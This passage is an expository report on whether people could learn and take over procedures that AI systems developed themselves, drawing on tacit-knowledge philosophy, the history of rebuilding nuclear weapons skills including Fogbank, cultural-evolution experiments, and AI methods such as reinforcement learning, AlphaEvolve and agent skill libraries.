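# Practices developed by AI systems that no human ever held, and whether people could take them over

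## The question and the ideas it needs

Organisations sometimes lose the ability to do a job, for example because staff retire or a budget lapses, and want it back years later. Historians and sociologists have examined this loss in human work, particularly in nuclear weapons design. A newer version of the problem arises when an AI system has been doing the job and people want to do it themselves again. Few writers have studied that version directly, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects (weapons work, games, cultural learning and software), and applying it takes some inference.

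A hypothetical river agency decides how much water to release from a chain of reservoirs. In one version of its history, half a dozen operators did this well for decades, then the agency cut the unit and the last of them retired. The agency must now train new operators. It has logbooks, perhaps a manual, and perhaps a retired operator who will still answer questions. It also knows that people can do the job, because its former operators did it.

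In the other version, an AI system took over the gates twelve years ago. It started with the operators' rules, then developed its own procedures through retraining and notes it kept for itself. For example, it opens one gate shortly before certain storms and holds another back, in a way that no engineer there would have chosen or can explain. Flood damage fell. Now the agency wants people to run the gates again, maybe because a regulator insists or the supplier has gone bankrupt. It can't ask a retired operator how the procedures work, because no operator ever used them.

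Writing on automation and lost skill is mostly about the first kind of loss. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how organisations that replace staff with AI lose the ability to diagnose new failures, interpret ambiguous signals, understand a system's history and train the next generation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes infrastructure so entangled with AI that people have lost the skills they would need to take control of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to the economy, culture and the state. The second river agency has this problem too, since its old operators are gone, but it also relies on something its people never had.

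### Doing and explaining

In this report, a *practice* is a repeatable way of getting a job done, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Holding a practice means being able to carry it out. Being able to explain it is a separate, stronger condition that many competent people never meet.

Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy, made this gap famous. According to Dennis's *The Less Apparent Component*, he had a political motive. He feared that states would try to plan science, and he held that the knowledge of working researchers was too personal for any state to possess. His argument doesn't depend on the politics. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well. Someone who studies her movements can work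 out some of what her muscles are doing, but she could already ride before the study, and a learner who masters each movement separately still has to learn to combine them. Attending to the parts can even spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

Polanyi also considered the objection that people teach skills all the time and so must be able to put them into words. He answered that instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not say. If that is right, learners rediscover part of a skill even when an expert is present. The second river agency's position is uncertain in large part because it is unclear how much more learners would have to rediscover with no human expert at all.

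Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but still can't swim. Ryle concluded that knowing how is a different kind of thing from knowing facts. Philosophers called intellectualists reply that knowing how is knowledge of a fact, held in a distinctively practical form.

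The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who takes the intellectualist side, models that practical form on a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that the system can already execute. Whichever side of the wider dispute is right, her model suggests that a correct description of a procedure helps a learner only if it breaks the procedure down into steps that the learner can take. A human expert's procedure necessarily consists of steps that a human can take, but an AI system's procedure may not. This is an inference from Pavese's account, which was not about handing work back to people.

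### Tacit and explicit knowledge

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes working definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists who studied weapons designers. *Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that people have written down or otherwise encoded, as in a blueprint, so that they can store and copy it without its holder. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. People pass it on mainly by working together.

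A practice that nobody can write down today may be possible to write down ten years from now. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the laboratory technique for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and laboratories now need only to train people to use it. In this case, though, the skill moved into equipment rather than to other people.

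Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought that "tacit" covered three different things, and Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates them:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could tell but has not told, because it is a secret or because it never occurred to them that the other person needed it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is tied to the body, like balance on a bicycle.
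- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part in that community's life, as they do with the unwritten rules of a language.

Collins holds that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but he sees no way to do so for the collective kind with current knowledge. In practice the three are mostly mixed together and feel the same to a learner. Much of the knowledge that people lacked when they tried to build an early type of laser was relational, but they still had to spend time with others who had built one. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on a community's standards.

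Collins himself raises an objection to applying any of this to AI. He denies that machines have knowledge at all, because they do not share human social life. That is one reason to speak of practices rather than knowledge, since one can accept his denial and still ask whether people could learn to do what the machine does.

### What an AI system has in place of a memory of the job

The *weights* of a trained neural network are the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and often its own stored notes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents differ from earlier generative models in that they act and directly affect their surroundings. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Traces have become common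 because developers now improve performance by letting models spend more computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A practice may be stored in an AI system's weights, in its notes, or partly in each. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes the knowledge that training embeds in the weights from what an agent picks up during use and stores in its memory. Notes are probably easier to inherit, since people can at least read them. But the same paper points out that such memories do not separate verified procedures from untested suggestions. The river agency's engineers might open the notes and find four hundred rules about storms, with no sign of which ones matter.

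Weights don't fit the definition of explicit knowledge neatly. They are symbols in a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, and a second machine that loads the copy has the practice at once, but no person can acquire it that way. In Collins's view, a string of symbols means nothing until someone interprets it. A computer can run the weights, but a person who opens the file sees only numbers. It seems best to treat a practice that exists only in weights as tacit for people, even though machines can share it by copying the file.

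### Forgotten, unwritten, never human

People can lack a practice because they forgot it, and documents don't necessarily restore it. The Stanford entry includes a variant of the swimming case in which a skilled swimmer loses her memory of how she swims, then watches a recording of herself swimming the day before. She now knows exactly how her own body is able to swim, but she would still drown if she tried.

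A practice may also be missing because nobody wrote it down, even though people somewhere have it. Carrigan's example is wearing fabric gloves to assemble centrifuges. Engineers in the Iranian centrifuge programme had plenty of information about building the machines, yet a significant number went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to destroy a rotor turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions per minute.

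An *AI-originated practice* is one that an AI system worked out for itself and that no person has ever carried out or explained. If a single engineer at the river agency had once run the gates the machine's way, even without understanding why it worked, the practice would not qualify.

These reasons can overlap. "Unwritten" describes the records, whereas "forgotten" and "never human" describe who has been able to do the work, so an unwritten practice can also be forgotten or never human. A single step cannot be both forgotten and never human, but a procedure can contain steps of each kind. That is probably the usual case for a system that took over from people. The river system began with the operators' rules, some of which the operators never recorded, and added its own.

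An AI system's memory may even hold the last traces of what its human operators knew. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that share know-how across an organisation, describes how agents' memories collect "residues" of human tacit knowledge, such as the context behind a decision or the lesson of an old failure. In Collins's terms, it claims to capture only relational tacit knowledge, not the somatic or collective kinds, which it treats as out of reach. An agency that examined such a memory might find knowledge from its own retired staff mixed with procedures that no person devised.

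### Three ways back to human operation

*Rebuilding* means restoring a lapsed function by recovering the practice of the people who once performed it. It needs learners, a place to practise, time, and whatever survives of the old skill in documents, equipment and living people. Dennis puts the training of a US nuclear weapons designer at roughly ten years for an excellent astrophysicist taught by experienced designers. If no experienced designers are left, the result may be what MacKenzie and Spinardi call *uninvention*, where the tacit knowledge behind a technology has died out and people would have to reinvent the technology instead of copying it.

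*Takeover* means that people learn and perform the practice the AI system now uses. For this the agency needs the system itself, or at least its weights, notes and a record of what it did. It also needs a way to turn these into a procedure that people can carry out, which may be impossible if the procedure depends on watching nine hundred gauges at once. An operator who can reliably run the gates the machine's way has taken over the practice even if nobody understands why it works, just as Polanyi's cyclist can ride without being able to explain how. Whether a regulator would accept an operator who cannot give reasons is a separate question.

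*Reversion* means that people give up the AI system's practice and return to an older human method. The river agency would go back to the rules of twelve years ago and accept somewhat worse floods. Reversion requires an older method that still suits present conditions and people who can still carry it out. If the old operators have retired and nobody kept up the skill, reversion includes rebuilding it. Some functions have no older method to go back to because people never performed them.

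An agency can mix these. It might revert on most of the river and attempt a takeover at the one dam where the old rules did badly.

### What "harder" would mean

Takeover should be compared with rebuilding for the same function and the same standard of performance. It could be harder because it is slower, needs more resources or is less likely to succeed. The answer can depend on the measure, since takeover might be quicker than rebuilding whenever it works and yet fail more often.

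Two kinds of difficulty are also easy to confuse. *Discovery difficulty* is how unlikely people are to find a practice unaided. *Transmission difficulty* is how unlikely a learner is to acquire it from someone or something that already has it. The gloves were hard to discover, and many centrifuges were wrecked first, but anyone could pass the practice on in one sentence. A weapons designer's judgement takes ten years to pass on, even when the teacher is in the next office. If no person ever came up with an AI system's procedure, that is some evidence that the procedure is hard to discover, but much weaker evidence that it is hard to transmit. Whether people can take it over depends mainly on transmission difficulty, as long as the system or a usable record of the system survives.

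Reversion, or going back to an older method, complicates the comparison. If people can revert at a tolerable loss, an agency may never need to try to take over the AI's practice, and the difficulty of doing so would matter little. Whether they can revert depends on how much the function has come to rely on the machine's better performance and whether anybody can still work the old way.

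## How people recover a skill they once had

Much of the evidence on rebuilding lost skills comes from nuclear weapons programs, which governments have stopped, restarted, and tried to copy from one another. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi make the central argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

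They accept that written knowledge, once enough copies exist, survives anything short of social catastrophe. But if a country stopped designing and producing warheads for long enough (they suggest two generations), it might still have diagrams, instructions and old warheads, and nobody who could use them to make new warheads.

A country that reinvented the bomb after losing the skill to build it might end up with a different skill. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered Palaeolithic stone-knapping techniques, but they can check only to a limited extent whether their ancestors worked the same way.

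All of this depends on how much of weapons design is tacit. To find out, MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the history of the first bomb and other countries' attempts to build one, and interviewed designers.

### Building the bomb, then copying it

The idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits at the Los Alamos laboratory. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had told his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining, because the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had thought the theoretical problems would need three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

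Engineering accounted for much of the difference, as the two sociologists stressed in a summary for The Independent. The physicists had expected the military to supply a gun that would fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was fast, small and light enough. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun design. They turned to implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes the core from all sides at once. No earlier use of explosives had called for such precision. The staff had to learn to mould the charges without cracks or bubbles, and they used more than 20,000 castings in 18 months of test implosions.

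This history shows that inventing the bomb was hard. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared national programmes to find out whether later teams had to repeat the work.

| Programme | Began | First test | Personal contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
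| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence from inside Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, decided that copying it was the safe course, but this still took four years. Khariton later said that the material from Fuchs hardly reduced the experimental work, because his people had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 staff at the start, an official wondered why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

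Britain was better placed, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to skip the laborious parts. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. Their explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they filled the gaps with PVC tape. They also changed the design of the core because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb. The British bomb, which was intended as a copy, took five years to build, longer than the original.

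Iraq bought precision furnaces, high-speed cameras and weapons-related computer programs from abroad, but after about fifteen years it still had no settled, practical design for a nuclear weapon. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also pushed it towards a harder way of obtaining bomb material.

The dates in the table are weaker evidence than they look. All these countries had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, and they differed in money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate from the dates how long a design takes. They also report that the first test in every new country seems to have worked. The early failures came at Livermore, the second American laboratory, whose first test in 1953 was so weak that it left its tower standing. If the tacit part of the work were extremely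 hard to re-create, we would expect more failures. The crucibles and the shrinking charges are better evidence, because the builders knew exactly what they wanted and still had to work out how to make it.

### What designers knew that their computers did not contain

By the 1980s American nuclear weapons designers worked with simulation programs, called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines. Decades of effort had gone into making the designers' knowledge explicit. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, and the designers among them said the codes still did not contain most of the skill.

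The codes left out important pieces of physics. One designer thought they explained 95 percent of the phenomena at best and sometimes only half. Boosting, in which fusion gas inside the core strengthens the explosion, caused the most difficulty. Fusion starts only after the fission explosion is under way, so laboratory experiments could reveal little about it. Designers therefore adjusted their codes against full nuclear tests, and considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25 percent of the measured yield. Even a correct prediction was weak evidence for a model, because tests mostly measured totals, and several different models could fit the same total. A model that fitted one test could also be badly wrong under other conditions.

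The designers filled this gap with what they called judgement. It meant knowing which parts of a code to trust, which approximations to make, and whether an ageing component or an unusual temperature would matter. Younger designers learned it by having senior colleagues review their results. One interviewee had tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Few people had it, and interviewees estimated that the country had about eighty good designers at the peak around 1976 and about fifty in the late 1980s.

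Manufacturing needed judgement too. Factories asked designers at Livermore whether nicks or scratches on parts mattered, and the designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. In one bonding process, workers had to spot when a metal surface turned shiny and then slightly hazy. The engineers tried several instruments, but none worked as well as the human eye.

A voluntary three-year pause in weapons testing that began in 1958 gives a small example of what happens when practice stops. Older interviewees remembered that people came to trust the codes more during the pause, especially once some senior staff had left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile. The staff had grown more confident without tests to correct them, and an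 organisation in that position may not notice that it has a skill to rebuild.

Many of the interviewees opposed a test ban, so they had an obvious motive to say that nothing could replace testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim explicit knowledge was enough, though they had some interest in doing so. That is a reasonable reply, but the evidence is also limited because nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons built close to the point of failure, and a cruder bomb tolerates more error.

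### How much reinvention a long break would force

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore qualify their conclusion. A country starting again would know that the task is possible, which the first builders did not. It could also draw on skills from neighbouring fields, such as reactor engineering and the design of armour-piercing explosives, and it might settle for a crude device. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that someone with the nuclear material could build one from kitchen mixing bowls and hand-kneaded plastic explosive, although he later put his name to a more cautious analysis. Nobody is known to have tried this. MacKenzie and Spinardi end by comparing the need for tacit knowledge to friction. They expect that rebuilding after a long break would take considerable effort even with full records, but they don't say the effort would be prohibitive.

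In the Nth Country Experiment, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible nuclear weapon design from unclassified sources alone. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory picked three postdoctoral researchers because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They worked between 1964 and 1967, chose an implosion design, which was harder than a gun-type one, and produced a plan that the laboratory's own experts judged workable.

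The result is evidence that people can design a basic bomb on paper without an apprenticeship, but it is much weaker evidence that they could build one. The three never handled plutonium, cast an explosive charge or assembled anything, and those were the tasks that had delayed the British and Soviet teams. They also had help that an isolated country would lack. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced weapons staff worked out what the result would have been. The same staff judged the final design, which the three could otherwise have checked only by building the device.

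### Knowledge held between people

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, revised the uninvention argument in 2007. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already described judgement as communal, but they focused mostly on designers and what they pass to their successors. Sims argued that the knowledge is held across many specialties and in the interactions between them, and that it changes over time as well as disappearing.

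When a part is scratched, a machinist notices the mark, an inspector decides that it is worth reporting, and a designer three states away decides whether it matters. Each needs a sense of what the others can and can't judge. If an agency rehired every designer but none of the machinists, it would recover only part of the skill.

People rebuilding a skill have to deal with what they have forgotten and also with what other groups changed while the work was suspended. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources listed the problems a factory meets when it remakes an old part: suppliers have closed, new safety rules prohibit a material, and "improved" components fail in new ways. Even a retired expert who remembered the old process perfectly would be remembering one suited to conditions that no longer exist.

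In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) asks what would make disarmament hard to reverse, and therefore what would make a weapons programme hard to rebuild. He treats such a programme as a large system that people have to keep going by funding it, training recruits, modernising its sites and persuading politicians that it is worth having. Borrowing from research on how everyday practices form and dissolve, he divides the system into materials, competencies and meanings, which are the shared beliefs that make the work seem legitimate and worthwhile. He adds institutions as a fourth element, and sees lasting disarmament as a matter of separating the four from one another.

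On this account, a rebuilder has to restore more than skill. A country might have the designers but no factory, or have both but no politician willing to fund the work. Ritchie doesn't think any amount of dismantling can guarantee that a programme is never revived. A state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and cost, could probably manage it. He calls his analysis speculative, because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed. His account and that of MacKenzie and Spinardi both suggest something about rebuilding in general, which is that a lost practice is harder to recover when less of the surrounding system has survived.

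### Fogbank

There is one well-documented case of an established nuclear power losing a practice and recovering it. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. The production facilities closed in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and found that it needed Fogbank again.

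The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes most of what followed. NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the work had retired or left. NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan to build a new production facility early, leaving two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. It would also consider developing a substitute.

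Little of this went as planned. NNSA set the substitute aside in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other weapons, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned. The new facility was due to open in March 2005 but started about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules. The delay halved the time for relearning.

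In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank the top priority for the laboratories and factories involved, but still missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead, which it completed in September 2008. Deliveries were delayed further, and in June 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* noted that the Navy had apparently not received any of the warheads. In a statement that August, which the Center reproduced, NNSA said it had resolved all the production issues and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

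The overrun came to $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute that NNSA had revived in 2007, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. (Some popular accounts give $92 million, because they count the substitute twice.)

Engineers at Los Alamos explained the technical fault in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original factory had purified one ingredient by a method that left an impurity behind. The impurity slightly altered the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that alteration. Nobody had documented this dependence, tested for it or controlled it. The new factory used a better purification method, which removed more of the impurity and so spoiled the product. The engineers then worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it as a separate step and monitored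 the amount.

GAO blamed the affair mostly on management rather than forgotten know-how, noting that the facility's late opening matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the weapons programme, goes further and cites the Los Alamos article as proof that restoring production took only some emphasis. The direct cost of fixing production partly supports this, since it was small beside the programme's total of around $3 billion. But the same impurity would have appeared if the factory had opened on time. Staff would have had another year to find it, and outsiders might never have heard of the problem.

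Fogbank also complicates the idea of lost knowledge, because the original workers could make the material without knowing why their process worked. If NNSA had kept them all, they could presumably have gone on making good Fogbank with the old equipment and ingredients. But interviewing them could not have uncovered the role of the impurity, because they didn't know about it. If a supplier had started selling a purer ingredient in 1985, they would probably have been baffled.

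The new team recovered a process that people had once carried out, and it also discovered a fact that no one had known. By the end it understood Fogbank better than the people who invented it. This was still rebuilding, because people had performed the whole process before. But the most important step was holding the impurity at the right level, and the original makers had done that only unintentionally, through their purification method.

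### Practices that work without an explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a much older example, from food processing, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a staple root crop in the Amazon, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots, then separate them into fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make it safe to drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

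A cook who tried to simplify the cassava procedure would be misled, because boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. The other steps would seem unnecessary. The remaining cyanide does its damage over years, and few people would connect a swollen thyroid or a nerve disorder with a change in cooking made long before. Henrich argues that cooks are safe because they follow the inherited procedure faithfully, and that they don't need to know what each step does. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a health problem in parts of the continent.

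Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019), they gave volunteers a wheel with four spokes and a weight that could slide along each one, and asked them to place the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The volunteers worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers also tested the volunteers' understanding by showing them pairs of wheels and asking which would roll faster.

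The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory of what made a wheel fast, but this made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most theories covered only one of the two relevant factors (how close the weights sit to the axle, and where the wheel's centre of mass lies at the start). People who received such a theory explored fewer arrangements and tended to understand the other factor worse.

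The finding is not secure. François Osiurak and colleagues partially replicated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did grow as the wheel improved. Adjusting four weights on a wheel is also far simpler than making a warhead or processing cassava. But both studies found that performance improved along a chain of learners, and neither gives a reason to think that a working practice always comes with a correct explanation.

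When people rebuild a practice, the safest first attempt is usually an exact copy, including the steps that look pointless, because a step may matter for reasons its users never knew. Improvements can wait until the copy works. The Fogbank engineers purified an ingredient, as most competent chemists would have done, and the purer ingredient caused the problem. A cassava cook who stopped after boiling would be making a similar mistake, but the cook might not see the result for years, while the Fogbank engineers could test their product in months.

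### What rebuilders start with

Even a badly run rebuilding effort starts with a good deal left over from the original work, some of it physical. Old products show what success looks like, and people can practise on surviving equipment. Occasionally these objects make rebuilding unnecessary. GAO found that when NNSA could neither make a substitute for an old plastic in the B61 bomb nor obtain more of the original, it took the plastic from other B61s it was dismantling.

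Records help too, though usually less than their owners expect. The Soviet team still had to run its own experiments, but the papers from Fuchs, together with published American information, let it pursue fewer approaches in parallel. For people rebuilding a skill with little money, records may be most useful for showing which approaches to ignore.

Former staff can supply what the records lack, for as long as they live and are willing to talk. An experienced person can recognise a failed batch on sight, or tell a newcomer which worries to drop. At Los Alamos, the physicists' early work on implosion was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple physical intuition reportedly came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a veteran of fluid dynamics. The Chinese, by contrast, remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to help them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Keeping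 skilled people in practice costs money. The $24 million spent on the idle warhead assembly plant was partly to avoid having to retrain its technicians.

People recovering a lost skill also know that humans can do it. This matters most at the start, when repeated failure might otherwise persuade them to stop. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Britain's 1952 test undermined a French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and that France committed itself two years later. The same knowledge can also make people careless, as it did when NNSA put off work on a substitute for Fogbank.

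Finally, the job they inherit has already been divided by people into parts that people can manage. Each step could be done with human senses, memory and working hours, and each specialty could be learned within a career. Tools did some of the work, and the Fogbank process did something that its operators never noticed, but the operators' own part was always something people could do.

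## How AI systems come to hold procedures of their own, and where these are kept

Developers typically set a goal for an AI system and a way to score results, and training or search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not people could carry it out. A new procedure may come from trial and error, from a search through computer programs, or from notes an agent writes after earlier tasks.

### Trial and error

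In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a score, and a training program adjusts its weights so that the actions that led to high scores become more likely. Suppose the river agency's supplier trained its system on simulated storms, with a higher score for less flood damage. At first the system opens gates more or less at random. In a few storms it opens one gate before the rain, which makes room in the reservoir and reduces the damage. Training then makes that choice slightly more likely in similar weather. After a few million storms, the system opens the gate early and at well-chosen times, though nobody has written a rule for when to do it.

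Engineers have trained schedulers for computing clusters in much the same way. A neural network summarises each job, and reinforcement learning produces a policy for deciding what runs where. According to *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024), such policies outperformed traditional methods but were still well short of being deployable.

Reward can also train a model to write procedures down. *SkillOS* (2026) describes a "curator", a model trained by reinforcement learning to maintain a library of instructions for other agents. In one example, the curator turned an agent's search for an object into a general routine for handling missing objects: search everywhere, confirm that the object isn't there, choose a substitute and carry on. The routine is readable and fairly obvious, but what the curator learned about which procedures are worth writing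 down is still in its weights.

### Searching through programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produces procedures as computer code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). People supply a starting program and an automatic test. Language models propose edits, the test scores each edited program, and a database keeps promising versions as starting points for more edits.

DeepMind used an early version of AlphaEvolve on Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, other jobs can't use its idle processors. Borg uses a scoring formula to help rank the machines that could take a job. AlphaEvolve started from the formula then in use and tested new candidates in a simulator built from records of past workloads.

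The formula it found fits in a few lines. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula prefers machines whose processors and memory the job would use evenly. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

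For example, if a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would take half its processors and risk stranding most of its memory.

The formula also beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and Google deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements there showed that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. It had been running for over a year by May 2025, according to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system.

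### Notes from earlier tasks

An agent can also acquire a procedure while its weights stay fixed. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), language models kept a text file of useful methods and revised it as they worked through a series of problems. One series had 100 rounds of the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. One answer for 7, 7, 8 and 11 is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11).

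GPT-4o solved 10 percent of the puzzles without the file and 99 percent with it. Early in the series with the file, it wrote a short program that tried the possible combinations. It saved the program and reused it on later puzzles instead of doing the arithmetic itself. A version with similar instructions but an empty file solved 19 percent.

Any programmer would know this method, so the model discovered nothing new to people. But it turned a single success into a standing procedure without being told to. The process isn't reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same kind of file, improved only from 12 to 14 percent because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. The models also had to judge for themselves whether a method worked, and smaller ones filled their files with flawed or incomplete strategies.

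### Where a successor would have to look

A procedure can be stored in several places, and where it is stored strongly affects people's chances of taking it over. The table below assumes that an organisation keeps its files but replaces the model. A procedure counts as documented if a competent person could read the steps from the record. Parts of the table are inference, since few people have yet tried to take over from an AI system in this way.

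| Where the procedure is | What a human successor would find | What disappears with the model | Documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers, if the supplier hands them over | All of it, unless someone keeps a working copy | No |
| Notes and skill files | Instructions and scripts of mixed quality | The model's ability to apply them well | Mostly, but often without reasons |
| Generated code | A program that still runs | Little, apart from help in revising it | The steps, but often not the reasons |
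| Conventions between agents | Logs of messages, perhaps in shorthand | The convention, unless the agents' memories survive | Only if the agents recorded what their terms mean |
| Surrounding systems | Schedules, equipment and habits that assume the AI's performance | Nothing at first, then things stop fitting together | Rarely in one place |

For a successor, a model's weights are the worst place for a procedure to be kept. A customer that uses the model over the internet may never have had a copy of the weights. According to *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a procedure trained into weights is also tied to one model and is difficult to inspect or undo.

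A procedure can sometimes be kept outside a model's weights. Chalef and colleagues work at Zep AI, which sells a service that turns records of agents' work into written instructions. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by giving a small model instructions drawn from its own attempts. The instructions raised the model's success about as much as, or more than, earlier researchers had reported from repeatedly retraining a model's weights. This deserves some caution because it is a vendor's comparison with another group's results. If it holds up elsewhere, organisations could often get most of the same improvement in a form that people can read.

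### Skill libraries

These written instructions usually take the form of a *skill*, a folder that an agent opens when needed. Anthropic published a common format for skills in December 2025. Each folder has a text file with a name, a description and instructions, and may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent sees only the name and description until it judges the skill relevant. People still write most skills, but researchers have recently tested how well agents can write their own.

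Agents do badly when they write a skill before attempting the task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three leading combinations of model and agent software and found that self-written skills lowered success rates by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with no skills, while skills curated by people raised them by 18 to 25 points. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar gap in finance tasks, where self-written skills barely changed the average score (0.371, against 0.366 with no skill) and curated ones raised it to 0.528.

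The results are different when agents can try the task, study what went wrong and revise. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent refined skills for 83 tasks this way. A model using the refined skills succeeded 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent using human-curated skills and 45.5 percent using none. On one task that involved exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the refining agent traced a failed check to a particular action and proposed a script to fix it.

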